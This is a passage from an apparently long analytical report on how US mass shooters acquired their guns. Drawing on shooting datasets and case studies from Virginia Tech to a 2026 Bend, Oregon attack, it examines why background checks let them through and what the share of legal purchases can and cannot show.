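| Made it from a kit or 3D-printed it | 6 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Received it as a gift | 4 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Other | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The share of attackers who bought their main gun from a dealer also depends on how the unknown cases are counted. The team could not establish the source for 49 of the 175 attackers. The 75 who bought from a dealer are 60 percent of the remaining attackers, but only 43 percent of all 175. If all 49 unknown attackers had also gone to a dealer, the share would be 71 percent.

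Only nine of the 126 attackers got their main gun through a private sale, though the private-sale gap gets much of the attention in arguments about background checks. The codebook has a category for black-market purchases, but the team placed no main gun in it. Some of the unknown guns may well belong there, for the reason given above. Even so, the pattern looks very different from ordinary gun crime, where most guns come from the secondary market.

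The Violence Project's figure of 13 percent for illegal purchases doesn't necessarily contradict the absence of black-market guns in the Rockefeller data, because the two may measure different things. A straw purchase is illegal, and so is a felon's purchase from a shop that failed to spot the conviction, but neither is a black-market deal.

The Rockefeller sample probably understates the dealers' share somewhat. Because the team selected cases with known warning signs, school attacks make up 25 percent of its sample, compared with 16 percent of all 370 shootings. School attackers are often too young to buy a gun, so a sample with more of them will include more guns taken from home.

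Attackers who buy guns often do so long before the attack. For the 125 guns with a known date, the attacker got the gun an average of 430 days before the shooting. The intervals ranged from one day to 12,207 days, or about 33 years. The longest interval alone adds nearly 100 days to the average, so the typical interval is probably much shorter.

State sales records would fill some of the gaps, because they include purchases that journalists never asked about. California's are the most useful so far. UC Davis' *Firearm Purchasing and Adverse Events Database* covers purchases from 1985 to 2018 and has been available to other researchers since October 2024. The university's researchers built it to compare the buying patterns of mass shooters with those of other gun buyers, and to test whether machine learning could identify buyers at extreme risk of violence. UC Davis Health's *Can records of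 firearm purchases help prevent mass shootings?* (2023) describes their early results, including a rise in handgun buying in the year before an attack.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Most mass shooters got their guns legally" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

- **Somebody bought the gun legally.** This is true of nearly every factory-made gun in the country, including the ones that thieves later steal. It reveals very little about the attacker.

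- **The attacker bought the gun legally.** The 77 percent figure is about this, for at least one gun per attacker. A legal purchase need not involve a check, however. The Violence Project's data begin in 1966, and nearly half of the shootings in the 2019 version happened before 2000. For most of those earlier years there was no national check to pass, and many private sales still need none.

- **The attacker passed a background check.** Schildkraut and colleagues found this for 77 of their 175 attackers, or 44 percent, counting all the guns each one brought. But passing a check doesn't make a purchase legal. Ten of the 77 had at least one disqualifying factor and should have been refused.

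- **Nothing in the attacker's past barred them from having a gun.** The Rockefeller team found no federal bar for 116 of the 175, or 66 percent. That group includes attackers who never went near a shop, such as adults who used a relative's gun.

Together, the last two figures mean that at least 67 of the 175 attackers (38 percent) passed a background check and had no known disqualifying factor, so the system worked as designed and they could still buy a gun. The real number could be higher because the sources of many guns are unknown.

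A legally bought gun can become illegal for its owner to keep before an attack. For example, someone may buy a rifle lawfully and come under a domestic violence protection order six months later, which makes it illegal to keep the rifle. This helps explain why two official findings seem to conflict. The FBI study found that nearly 75 percent of active shooters had legally bought or possessed their guns, but according to Secret Service findings reposted by the website Crime in America, many of the attackers' guns were illegally possessed at the time of the attack. Some of the difference surely also comes from the agencies studying different attackers in different years.

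### School shooters and the Bend attack

School shootings are the main exception to the pattern of legal purchase. According to the National Institute of Justice, more than 80 percent of the people who attacked elementary, middle and high schools stole their guns from family members. That is roughly 11 of about 13 people, since such attackers were 7.6 percent of the 172 in the data. Despite the small sample, a high rate of theft is very plausible, because most of these attackers were students and a dealer may not sell even a rifle to anyone under 18.

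Peterson and Densley found that college attackers, by contrast, typically used handguns they had obtained legally, and that workplace attackers, mostly men in their forties, used guns they legally owned. The share of legal purchases in any dataset therefore depends partly on how many school attacks it contains.

Researchers also disagree about what to call it when a teenager takes a parent's gun. The National Institute of Justice describes it as stealing. Schildkraut and colleagues count theft separately from guns the attacker could reach at home, and the home-access category is larger. Some of the 19 percent who "stole" guns in the Violence Project's data might count as home access in the Rockefeller data.

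These categories can blur, as they did in a recent case. In mid-October 2026, a 16-year-old boy used a Mossberg Maverick 88, a pump-action shotgun, to kill four people at Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend, Oregon, where he had once been a student. A local resident followed him into the building and shot him dead.

The boy's mother had bought the shotgun, according to sources close to the investigation cited in the Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) report *Oregon gun laws complicate prosecution in Bend shooting* (2026). CBS News' *Gun used in Oregon elementary school shooting was birthday gift* (2026) cited sources who said she bought it legally in August 2026 and gave it to her son for his birthday, for recreational use. Officials had not yet disclosed how he got the shotgun when OPB published its report on October 21.

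If the CBS account is right, someone other than the attacker bought the gun legally. Oregon requires a check on nearly every gun sale, but a check could have searched only the mother's record. Levenson (2026) explains in *A 16-year-old carried out the Bend school shooting* that Oregon prohibits anyone under 18 from possessing a firearm, with a few exceptions. A researcher could code this gun as a gift, as access at home, or as a straw purchase, which the codebook describes as a gun that another person bought on the attacker's behalf.

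It was unclear in late October whether the mother would face charges. An Oregon lawyer who specializes in firearms told OPB that prosecutors would need evidence that she knew about her son's mental state and disregarded the risk, and that such evidence is rare. Prosecutors in Michigan and Georgia have found it. A Michigan court sentenced both parents of the boy who attacked Oxford High School in 2021 to 15 years in prison for involuntary manslaughter, with parole possible after 10. In Georgia, the father of the boy who attacked Apalachee High School in 2024 had bought his son a rifle even though police had investigated the boy's threats of a mass shooting. A jury convicted the father of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. These cases depended on what the parents knew about their children, which no search of the parents' records would have uncovered.

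### A criminal record is not a ban

According to the National Institute of Justice article, 64.5 percent of mass shooters had a prior criminal record. Everytown finds that only one in four was legally barred from having a gun. Both can be true because most encounters with the law don't bar a person from buying one.

Under federal law, an arrest that ends without a conviction does not disqualify someone from buying a gun, and neither does a conviction for most minor offenses. In most states, a young man with two convictions for disorderly conduct and a dropped assault charge can pass the background check.

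The Rockefeller data show this for a single group of attackers:

| Of 175 attackers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had earlier contact with police or federal agents | 112 | 64% |
| Had a verified criminal history (a conviction or an alternative such as a diversion program) | 52 | 30% |
| Had a verified history of domestic violence | 42 | 24% |
| Had at least one federal disqualifying factor | 59 | 34% |

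Police contact is a broad measure that includes arrests for assault as well as welfare checks and interviews with witnesses. One attacker had 115 contacts with police over various offenses before the shooting.

At least 30 percent of the attackers had a criminal history. The team could not settle the question for 75 attackers, and 52 of the other 100 had one. Among the disqualifying factors, the team counted 12 state felony convictions, three federal felonies, two domestic violence misdemeanors and one state misdemeanor. So at most 18 of the 52 attackers with a criminal history, about a third, had a conviction that barred them from having a gun.

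The pattern is similar for domestic violence. Of the 42 attackers with a verified history of it, at most nine were barred from having guns because of it, seven under a protection order and two for a misdemeanor conviction. At least 16 of the 42 had come into contact with police over the violence. The ban applies only if a court has acted, and often no court had.

Age was the most common disqualifying factor, accounting for 24 of the 59 barred attackers. Without these juveniles, 35 of the remaining 151 attackers (23 percent) were barred. This is close to Everytown's figure of one in four, although Everytown covers a different set of shootings.

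The Violence Project's 64.5 percent figure is probably closer to the share of attackers who had police contact than to the share who had convictions. The group's 2026 data put the share who had "contact with the criminal justice system" at 58 percent. In the same publication, Peterson and Densley write that most potential attackers have no criminal record, which they would be unlikely to write if they thought nearly two-thirds of past attackers had convictions. The 64.5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that checks should have stopped most mass shooters.

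### How much do the definitions matter?

The number of mass shootings depends heavily on how they are defined. For 2017, Booty and colleagues found 346 in the Gun Violence Archive, 22 in the FBI's national homicide data, 18 in Everytown's list and 11 in Mother Jones's. Only the attack on a concert in Las Vegas and a shooting spree in Rancho Tehama, California, appeared on all four lists. The Violence Project has seven for that year.

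Applying one rule to every list only partly reconciles them. When the researchers kept only shootings with at least four deaths, the counts still ranged from 5 to 24. Everytown and the FBI homicide data both use that threshold, yet they had only ten cases in common. Some of the disagreement comes from errors. The FBI data omit the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, one of the deadliest in US history, and list seven deaths for an Arkansas shooting that had one.

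Many mass shooters had a record or police contact that did not bar them from buying guns. This explains most of the gap between the 64.5 percent with a record and the one in four who were barred, and the definition of a mass shooting explains much less. The Rockefeller data use a single definition and show nearly the same gap, with 64 percent having had police contact and 34 percent barred, or 23 percent among adults.

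The share of mass shooters who bought their guns legally depends on which list of shootings is used. The Violence Project, Mother Jones, the FBI and the Rockefeller team all study public attacks, and in all four lists legal or dealer purchases make up most of the cases with a known source. The death threshold does not seem to affect this, since it ranges from no minimum to four deaths across the lists.

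Including street and family shootings might change the share of mass shooters found to have bought their guns legally. The Gun Violence Archive doesn't consistently record details about the shooters, so its data can't show how they got their guns. Many of its cases involve gangs or drugs, and there is little reason to expect those shooters to buy from dealers more often than other armed offenders do. In 2017 the archive had about 50 shootings for every one on the Violence Project's list. If a news report gives the archive's count of about one mass shooting a day and then says that 77 percent of mass shooters bought their guns legally, it is combining figures for two almost entirely different groups of people.

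## Why did the checks let these attackers through?

Mass shooters have gotten past background checks in five main ways:

| What happened | Attacks | What a repair would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on record barred the buyer | Las Vegas, 2017 | A change in who may buy guns, or how many |
| A disqualifying record existed, but the check missed it | Virginia Tech, 2007; Charleston, 2015; Sutherland Springs, 2017 | Better record-keeping and follow-up |
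| People raised the alarm, but no court acted on it | Parkland, 2018; Buffalo, 2022; Lewiston, 2023 | A way to turn a warning into a legal bar |
| The state withdrew its approval but left the gun with its owner | Aurora, Illinois, 2019 | Someone to collect the gun |
| A dealer's check stopped the buyer, and a private seller ran none | Midland and Odessa, Texas, 2019 | Checks on private sales, or closer policing of sellers |

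Congress has mostly responded by trying to improve the records. That helps only when a disqualifying record exists and the check misses it, and such cases seem to be a minority. James Alan Fox, a Northeastern University criminologist who has studied mass shootings for decades, says most mass shooters got their guns legally because nothing in their backgrounds disqualified them. Lisa Marie Pane of the Associated Press reported his view in 2019, along with several exceptions. The Rockefeller team found no federal bar for two-thirds of the attackers it studied, which supports Fox's view.

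### A clean record: Las Vegas

On October 1, 2017, a 64-year-old man fired from the 32nd floor of a Las Vegas hotel into a crowd of about 22,000 people at a country music festival. He killed 58 people, according to the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's final report (2018), which also recorded about 869 injuries. Investigators searching for an arrest history found only traffic citations. He had worked as an accountant and made a lot of money in real estate.

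The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's earlier *Force Investigation Team Report* (2018) concluded that he had bought all his guns and ammunition legally and had committed no crime until he fired into the crowd. The claim that he had committed no earlier crime may be too strong, because police found several hundred images of child sexual abuse on a laptop in his hotel room. But nobody had reported those images before the attack, so a records search could not have found them.

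The unusual thing about him was how fast he bought guns. He bought 29 between 1982 and September 2016, then more than 55, mostly rifles, in the next twelve months. He bought the last one, a bolt-action rifle, from a gun store three days after checking into the hotel and three days before the attack.

Under federal law, nobody was in a position to see this pattern. Each check searched the same clean record, and the FBI does not keep records of passed checks. Dealers have to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, but a similar rule for rifles covers only four states on the Mexican border, and Nevada is not one of them. Three days after the attack, a senior ATF agent said that authorities would not be notified of rifle purchases, according to the Associated Press' *Las Vegas Gunman Bought 33 Weapons In Last Year* (2017). Police later raised the count of 33.

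A rifle-reporting rule in Nevada might have drawn an agent's attention to him, but it probably would not have stopped him, because the agent would have found a wealthy gambler who was breaking no gun law. Congress has not extended the reporting rule to rifles nationwide. The FBI's *Key Findings of the Behavioral Analysis Unit's Las Vegas Review Panel (LVRP)*, which took nearly a year, identifies no single motive and reports no evidence that he had told anyone of his plan. People around him had noticed his mental and physical decline and some worrying behavior, but none took it as preparation for an attack.

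Buying in bulk is not typical either. Axios' *Many mass shooters acquire guns legally* describes several later attackers who bought far fewer guns. The Louisville bank attacker of 2023 bought his rifle about a week before the attack, and the Uvalde school attacker of 2022 bought two rifles days before. The Nashville school attacker of 2023 legally bought seven guns from five local shops, so no single dealer saw them all, and hid them at home.

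Some attackers had passed the checks for a concealed-carry permit as well as the check at the gun counter. *Mass Shootings*, by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, counts at least 37 mass shootings since 2007 that involved people with these permits. Official approval, which sometimes requires fingerprints and training, therefore does not rule out a later attack. Millions of Americans have such permits, so the count does not show that permit holders are especially dangerous.

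### Virginia Tech: a ruling that never left the court

A student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech on April 16, 2007, with two pistols he had obtained from licensed dealers that February and March. He should have failed both background checks. In December 2005 a special justice, a judicial officer who hears commitment cases in Virginia, had found him a danger to himself because of mental illness and ordered outpatient treatment. Under federal rules, such a finding bars a person from having a gun, even if the court does not send them to a hospital.

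Virginia's law was less clear. Court clerks had to send the state police any order for involuntary admission to a facility, and most people took that to mean inpatient care only. Nobody sent the court's ruling to the state police, who run Virginia's checks. Both dealers received approval, and the student left each shop with a pistol within minutes. He had answered no to the form's question about mental health rulings. He may have lied, or not realized that the question covered his case.

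Only 22 states were sending any mental health records to the federal system at the time, and the FBI said Virginia sent the most.

These purchases were illegal under federal law, but many accounts still describe them as legal, including *Firearm Disqualification and Rights Restoration Among Adults with Mental Illness in Virginia*, a 2025 journal article. A researcher who relied on such accounts would count the buyer among the attackers who bought their guns legally, which is one way the 77 percent figure could be slightly too high.

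Within weeks, Virginia's governor, Tim Kaine, ordered state agencies to collect outpatient orders and treat them as disqualifying. The Giffords Law Center reports that the state wrote part of that order into law in 2008, and in 2014 gave judges until the end of the next business day to send the information to the court clerk. The fix would have worked in the student's case, because his ruling came about fourteen months before he got his first pistol, which left plenty of time to report it.

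The national fix took longer. U.S. Congress' *NICS Improvement Amendments Act of 2007* (2008) ordered federal agencies to send their disqualifying records to the Attorney General at least quarterly. It offered states, whose reporting is voluntary, grants to computerize their court records. States that supplied at least 90 percent of their disqualifying records would no longer have to pay a 10 percent share of certain other grants, while those that fell far short risked losing some federal funds. The act also required federal agencies that issue mental health rulings to let people apply to regain their gun rights.

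Congress acknowledged in the act that this failure had happened before. In 2002 a man killed a priest and a parishioner at a church in Lynbrook, New York. He had passed a background check despite a disqualifying psychiatric commitment and a restraining order, because NICS lacked the records. When the act passed, NICS also could not access nearly 21 million criminal records.

Incentives worked slowly. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) complained that the gap should have closed by then, four years after Virginia Tech. It cited a man whom Maine had committed to a psychiatric hospital and who passed checks because the state had not sent the record. Police arrested him in Miami in August 2008 for threatening Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate, and federal agents recovered a gun he had acquired in Maine. The act had become law only seven months before his arrest, so his case shows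 the gap but is weaker evidence that the law failed.

### Charleston: the wrong police department

On June 17, 2015, a gunman killed nine worshippers at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. His background check had turned up a trace of the disqualifying record. According to the district court's *Amended Order and Opinion*, police in Columbia had arrested him on a drug charge on February 28, and on April 11 he went to a licensed dealer to buy the pistol he used.

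The FBI examiner needed the police report on the arrest to see whether it proved unlawful drug use, which would bar him even without a conviction. The state's records listed the wrong agency. The arrest was in a part of Columbia in Lexington County, so the examiner contacted the county sheriff's office instead of the Columbia police.

The sheriff's office told her that same afternoon to try the Columbia police, according to Courthouse News's account of the appeal ruling. Instead, she looked through a list of law enforcement agencies in Lexington County and never saw the report. The sale became a default proceed, and the buyer came back to collect the pistol.

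Nobody in the later lawsuit disputed that a proper check would have stopped the sale, according to Justia's *Sanders v. United States* (2019). The appeals court found that the examiner skipped a mandatory step by not contacting the arresting agency, PBS reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Can Mass Shooting Victims Sue the United States?* (2019) notes that the FBI admitted to oversights. The appeals court ruled that neither the general protection for officials' judgment calls nor the Brady Act's immunity clause shielded the government from the victims' claims.

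A government lawyer told the court that FBI examiners handle about 22,000 inquiries a day, which makes such a mistake easier to understand. At that volume, the same kind of mistake has probably happened many times without anyone noticing, because most people who wrongly pass a check do not commit a massacre.

Campaigners responded by asking for a deadline longer than three business days. Congress has since lengthened it only for buyers under 21, and the Charleston gunman had turned 21 eight days before he went to the shop. Extra time might not have stopped him. The examiner learned on the first afternoon which agency to call, but nobody at the FBI finished the check in the 67 days between the attempted purchase and the attack. If someone had, ATF agents would have been responsible for recovering the pistol. A longer deadline helps only if somebody keeps working on the case. Accurate agency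 listings and a second person to review stalled cases might have helped more.

### Sutherland Springs: a duty that nobody enforced

On November 5, 2017, a gunman killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Pane reports that the gunman had bought four guns from licensed dealers in Texas and Colorado and had passed the required checks. While he was in the Air Force, a court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and her child and sentenced him to a year of confinement and a bad conduct discharge. The conviction barred him from having guns, but the discharge did not, because federal law names only dishonorable discharges. The Air Force never reported the conviction to the FBI.

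The court-martial took place in 2012, more than four years after Congress had ordered federal agencies to report such records every quarter, but nobody outside the Air Force was checking whether it complied. When the Air Force reviewed its files after the attack, it found several dozen similar omissions, which it blamed on gaps in "training and compliance measures."

Congress responded in March 2018 with the Fix NICS Act. Federal agencies must now certify twice a year whether they are reporting their records and write four-year plans for improvement. The Department of Justice publishes the results and names agencies that fall behind. States and tribes must have plans too.

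### Have the reporting laws worked?

The newest figures, from a September 2025 Department of Justice report, cover January 2022 to June 2023. All 46 federal agencies that had to file certifications did so. In each of the three six-month periods, only the Department of Defense, which includes the Air Force, reported that it was not in compliance.

Its own figures show what it was sending:

| Defense Department records sent to NICS | Jan–June 2022 | July–Dec 2022 | Jan–June 2023 |
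|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use or addiction | 15,792 | 15,427 | 14,803 |
| Felony convictions | 540 | 487 | 633 |
| Felony charges | 541 | 465 | 525 |
| Protection orders | 93 | 120 | 192 |
| Dishonorable discharges | 95 | 122 | 92 |
| Domestic violence misdemeanors | 50 | 64 | 105 |
| All records, including a few others | 17,118 | 16,690 | 16,355 |

More than 90 percent of these records concern drug use. Records like those missing in the Sutherland Springs case are far less common, although the number of records of domestic violence misdemeanors doubled in a year. That could mean better reporting or more convictions. In each period the department sent a few hundred more records than it said it had created or held, so its counts are rough.

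The Defense Department said it relies on figures from the heads of its branches and could not rule out small discrepancies. It blamed the lack of a department-wide policy. In 2023, more than five years after the Fix NICS Act, a draft of that policy was still under review. The Justice Department nevertheless rated Defense as substantially compliant, because the rating measures an agency's progress against its own plan, not the share of disqualifying records that reach the FBI.

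The same lenient standard applies to the states. The Justice Department found all 50 substantially compliant in 2022, two years after the survey that found many felony charges without a recorded outcome.

Some of the improvement is real. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services cut the share of its criminal records with no recorded outcome from 27 percent in 2017 to 4 percent in 2023. Customs and Border Protection began sending its records automatically, which had led to 530 denials by June 2022, nearly half of them in the previous six months. The Internal Revenue Service has been sending convictions dating back to 1977. It also found that some of its agents thought they could skip the paperwork if another agency had worked on the case.

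The laws have therefore closed some gaps, but these figures don't show how many remain, because each agency counts its own records. If a clerk overlooks a conviction, it will usually be missing from both the agency's total and the number it sent, so the agency will appear to have reported everything.

### Warnings that never became a legal bar: Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston

Attackers gave some sign beforehand in nearly half of the shootings that the Rockefeller team identified. But a warning stops a gun sale only if a court or agency acts on it in a way that legally disqualifies the buyer.

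On February 14, 2018, a 19-year-old killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Fortune (2018) reported that he had passed a background check at a gun store. School officials had warned local police about his violent and racist threats. A caller also warned the FBI about him the month before the attack, and the FBI later admitted that it had failed to pass the warning on, but by then he had owned his rifle for nearly a year. Even if an examiner had known about every threat when he bought it, the examiner could not have refused the sale, because the gunman had no disqualifying conviction or mental health ruling.

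The most popular proposal after the Parkland shooting was universal background checks, which would extend checks to private sales. Fortune cited a poll in which 97 percent of Americans supported them. There may be good reasons to adopt them, but they would not have stopped the Parkland gunman, who bought from a shop and passed a check. Within weeks, Florida adopted measures that addressed the problem more directly, including red flag orders and a minimum age of 21 for buying any gun.

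Buffalo is a harder case because New York already had a red flag law. In May 2022, an 18-year-old killed ten people at a supermarket there. The authorities had earlier required him to have a psychological evaluation after he made threatening comments at his high school, but it did not lead to a commitment, and nobody obtained a red flag order. Reason's *Why Background Checks Do Not Stymie Mass Shooters* points out that he therefore had no disqualifying criminal or psychiatric record when he bought the rifle from a licensed dealer.

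The dealer's judgment didn't stop the sale either. The shop's owner said afterwards that nothing about the young man had raised suspicion and that he hardly remembered him.

New York's governor responded by ordering the state police to seek a red flag order whenever they have grounds for one. In June 2022, after the Buffalo and Uvalde attacks, Congress passed the law that gives the FBI more time to check buyers under 21. Examiners must also ask state juvenile justice and mental health offices and the local police about these buyers. Those inquiries might have revealed the Buffalo attacker's school threat, but the examiner could not have refused the sale because he had no disqualifying record.

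An Army reservist killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023. His family and fellow reservists had reported his paranoia and threats, and one reservist had warned a superior that the man might commit a mass shooting. The attacker had spent two weeks in a psychiatric hospital that summer, but no court had ordered his commitment, and he had bought the rifle legally shortly before he went in.

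An independent state commission concluded in 2024 that the local sheriff's office had enough evidence to take him into protective custody and begin removing his guns under an existing Maine law, but the office did not. A better background check could not have helped, because he already had the rifle. Maine voters approved a broader red flag law in November 2025.

James Densley of the Violence Project has said that the law often cannot stop people from buying a gun, whatever the warning signs, unless they have a felony conviction or an involuntary commitment. The rule makes sense because most people reported by a neighbor or a school will never shoot anyone, and refusing buyers over unproven complaints would take away a legal right without a hearing. But it depends heavily on somebody bringing the serious cases to court, as Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston show.

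### Aurora: the state revoked his card but left him the gun

Illinois requires gun owners to hold a state card. In 2014 a man got a card and bought a handgun after the first search missed his 1995 felony conviction in Mississippi for aggravated assault. Soon afterwards he applied for a permit to carry a concealed gun, and the fingerprints he supplied led the state police to the conviction. They revoked his card and told him to give up the gun.

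He never did, and the police did not take it from him, according to Pane. In February 2019 he killed five co-workers and wounded six other people at a manufacturing plant in Aurora, outside Chicago.

The case began with a missed record, and better records or a fingerprint check at the first application would have stopped the purchase. But the state found its mistake soon after the sale and had about five years to collect the gun from his home before he used it in the attack.

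Often nobody is responsible for taking guns from people who become prohibited from having them. Global News' *Several U.S. mass shooters exploited gaps, errors to obtain weapons* explains that federal law has no mechanism for seizing these guns. Very few states have one either, according to the Sentinel Colorado, and the 2025 article on Virginia describes police agencies that often had no policy for removing guns from people who acquired a disqualifying record. ATF's retrievals cover a different situation, in which a sale went ahead before the FBI finished a check.

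Illinois partly fixed the problem in 2021 with a law that encourages but does not require applicants for the card to give fingerprints. The law also set up a state police task force to pursue people who keep guns after losing their cards. This work is slow and sometimes dangerous, which may be why legislators have found it easier to pass laws about databases. Officers must visit people who are likely to be armed and have already ignored a letter.

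### Midland and Odessa: the check worked, and he bought a rifle elsewhere

On August 31, 2019, a gunman killed seven people as he drove through Midland and Odessa, Texas. Five years earlier, he had tried to buy a gun and failed a background check because of a mental health ruling. About two years after that, he bought the rifle he used in the attack from a private seller, who did not run a check and was not required to under Texas law.

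The obvious fix is to require a background check on every gun sale, but neither Congress nor Texas has done so. Virginia's review panel recommended this after the Virginia Tech attack, although the student there had bought his guns from licensed dealers. According to Campus Safety's *Virginia Tech Panel Review*, the state had adopted 74 of the panel's 91 proposals by the summer of 2019, but not this one. That July, Republican legislators in Virginia ended a special session on gun laws after 90 minutes without debating any bills.

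In the Texas case, the law already required the seller to have a federal license and run a check on every customer, because he was buying guns and reselling them for profit. He pleaded guilty to dealing without a license and received a two-year prison sentence, but only after the attack led investigators to him.

A universal background check requirement would still have made enforcement easier. Prosecutors must show a pattern of buying and reselling to prove unlicensed dealing, but under a universal rule a single unchecked sale would be an offense. A check would also have warned an honest seller that the buyer could not legally have the rifle. A seller willing to break the licensing law might have ignored a universal rule too, as many private sellers in California seem to have done in the 1990s.

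## What does the share of legal purchases prove about the checks?

When the checks let a mass shooter through, the most common reason seems to be that there was nothing on record to find. Many people conclude from this that background checks don't work. After the Buffalo attack, Reason used the National Institute of Justice's figures to subtract the 13 percent of mass shooters who had made illegal purchases, and concluded that checks would have been "no obstacle in 87 percent of the cases." But the 87 percent includes attackers who stole their guns, and some of them may have done so because they couldn't buy one.

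The bigger mistake is to conclude that checks don't work because most attackers passed them. Databases of mass shootings contain only the shootings that happened, so they leave out any attack that a refused buyer gave up on. Similarly, every burglar whom the police find inside a house got past the lock, but to judge the lock, one also has to know about the burglars who tried the door and left.

### Attacks that never happened

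Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each plan a mass shooting and try to buy a gun from a shop. The checking agency approves 70 and refuses 30. Of the 30, 20 give up and ten get a gun some other way, so 80 attacks take place. Seventy of the 80 attackers, or 87.5 percent, bought their guns legally. Someone who studied only those 80 attacks might call the checks nearly useless, although they prevented 20.

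If none of the 30 gives up, all 100 attacks take place and the legal share is 70 percent, which makes the checks look better by this measure even though they prevented nothing.

| Refused, out of 100 would-be attackers | Refused people who give up | Attacks that happen | Attackers who bought legally | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 70% | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 80 | 87.5% | 20 |
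| 30 | 30 | 70 | 100% | 30 |
| 50 | 33 | 67 | 75% | 33 |
| 23 | 0 | 100 | 77% | 0 |
| 50 | 35 | 65 | 77% | 35 |

A check that leads more of the refused people to give up therefore raises the legal share. Disqualifying more of the dangerous people also improves a check, but it lowers the share unless everyone refused gives up. In the fourth row the agency refuses 50 people instead of 30, and two-thirds of them still give up. The checks prevent 33 attacks instead of 20, yet the legal share falls from 87.5 to 75 percent.

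If the agency refuses a fraction *r* of would-be attackers, and a fraction *g* of those give up, the legal share among the attacks that happen is (1 − *r*) / (1 − *rg*), and the fraction of attacks prevented is *rg*. Researchers can observe only the legal share, which isn't enough to determine *r* and *g*. As the last two rows show, the well-known 77 percent is equally consistent with a check that prevents no attacks and one that prevents more than a third of them.

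The example leaves out people who use a relative's gun and never visit a shop, and people who drop the idea because they expect to fail the check. It also assumes that somebody who gives up on a gun gives up on the attack, but that person may still find another way to kill a crowd. In the New Orleans attack of January 1, 2025, the attacker killed 14 people with a vehicle before he fired a shot.

### What the reply leaves open

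The 77 percent figure is compatible with background checks preventing some attacks, so it does not prove that they fail, but it does not show that they have prevented any. That depends on how many refused attackers give up, which nobody has measured.

The closest evidence is the California studies, in which people who were refused a handgun had somewhat fewer arrests for gun and violent crimes than similar people who were able to buy one. Those studies concern ordinary violence. A man who gets into fights may be less dangerous without a pistol, but a person planning a massacre has a reason to keep looking for a gun. James Alan Fox thinks most mass shooters are very determined. The Midland and Odessa gunman, for example, bought his rifle more than two years after failing a check.

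The direct test is whether mass shootings become rarer where checks become stricter, but there are too few attacks to tell. Fox estimated in 2022, in a Washington Post analysis that the Sun Journal reprinted, that new gun laws might prevent one attack a year out of seven or eight. If the yearly number fell from eight to seven, and attacks occur independently of each other, chance alone would still move the count up or down by about three a year. Detecting the drop would take roughly 60 years of data before the change and another 60 after it, even if nothing else changed in the meantime.

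Comparing states helps a little, but such studies have little statistical power because there are only 50 states and mass shootings are rare, according to RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*. David Hemenway, a public health professor at Harvard, told Sherman (2020), in *Do gun background checks work?*, that researchers also usually lack data on individual shooters, including whether they could have passed a check.

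RAND, which spent a decade reviewing studies of gun laws, found the evidence on background checks and mass shootings inconclusive, its researcher Andrew Morral said in PBS's *How do gun laws affect mass shootings*. His colleague Rosanna Smart later told Governing that only a ban on high-capacity magazines had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. The last scheduled edition of RAND's review (2026) included 207 studies, up from 67, but Smart said that many areas still lacked rigorous research.

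However many attacks the checks have prevented, the purchase data show that a records search cannot catch some attackers. At least 38 percent of the attackers in the Rockefeller data passed a check and had no known disqualifying factor. They could still have bought a gun if every court had filed its records on time and every examiner had called the right police department. In the invented example, they are the 70 people the agency approves, who attack in every row that starts with 30 refusals, including the row where the check stops everyone it refuses.

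### Why not test for future attackers?

A test that looked for signs of a coming attack instead of old convictions might catch people the records miss. But even an excellent test would mostly flag innocent people, because the base rate, the share of gun buyers who will become mass shooters, is so low.

Agencies handled about 22.4 million applications in 2021, according to Davis and colleagues. As another invented example, suppose that five of them came from future mass attackers. The true number is unknown, but five is a reasonable guess because *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 attacks in 2025 under a broad definition, and many such attackers do not buy from a dealer.

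A test that correctly flagged 99 percent of future attackers and correctly cleared 99 percent of everyone else would be far more accurate than any that exists. It would probably catch all five attackers, but it would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other applications, or about 224,000. That is some 45,000 false alarms for each real attacker. For even half of the flagged buyers to be real attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 4.5 million applications.

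Refusing all 224,000 would be hard to defend, since a refusal takes away a legal right. Investigating them might be easier to defend, and at two hours per case it would take only about 220 full-time investigators, which a government could afford. But the investigators would have to pick out five people from 224,000 with only two hours for each, and people with far more time have failed at this. John Lott, an economist who founded the Crime Prevention Research Center and opposes most gun controls, found that about half of mass public shooters had seen a mental health professional, and that none of those professionals had identified them as dangerous, according to The Washington Times (2024).

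The same test produces far fewer false alarms per attacker in a smaller group where a larger share of people are dangerous. If one in every thousand people whom relatives, schools or colleagues reported as a threat was a future attacker, the test would produce about ten false alarms for each attacker instead of 45,000. This is why a warning from somebody who knows the person is so much more useful than a scan of all buyers, and why the failures at Parkland, Buffalo and Lewiston mattered so much.

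### California's purchase records

The Las Vegas gunman's buying spree suggests that a purchase history might contain warning signs. Researchers at UC Davis, led by Hannah Laqueur, looked for such signs in California's handgun sales records. The project's final report is *Firearm Purchase Behavior and Subsequent Adverse Events* (Laqueur, 2024).

The team searched four databases and found 55 people who had committed mass or active shootings in California between 1985 and 2018, excluding attacks linked to gangs, drugs or organized crime. Twenty-two of them attacked in 1996 or later, when the state's detailed records begin, and appeared in those records as authorized handgun buyers. The team matched each of the 22 with 15 other handgun buyers of the same sex and age who had not committed such an attack, and compared their purchase histories.

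Tomsich, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *Firearm acquisition patterns and characteristics of California mass and active shooters*, reported three clear differences:

| Compared with matched buyers | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A past denial | 23.43 | 4.55 to 120.59 |
| Each handgun bought in the year before the attack | 5.58 | 2.34 to 13.33 |
| Each additional year since the last purchase | 0.79 | 0.68 to 0.90 |

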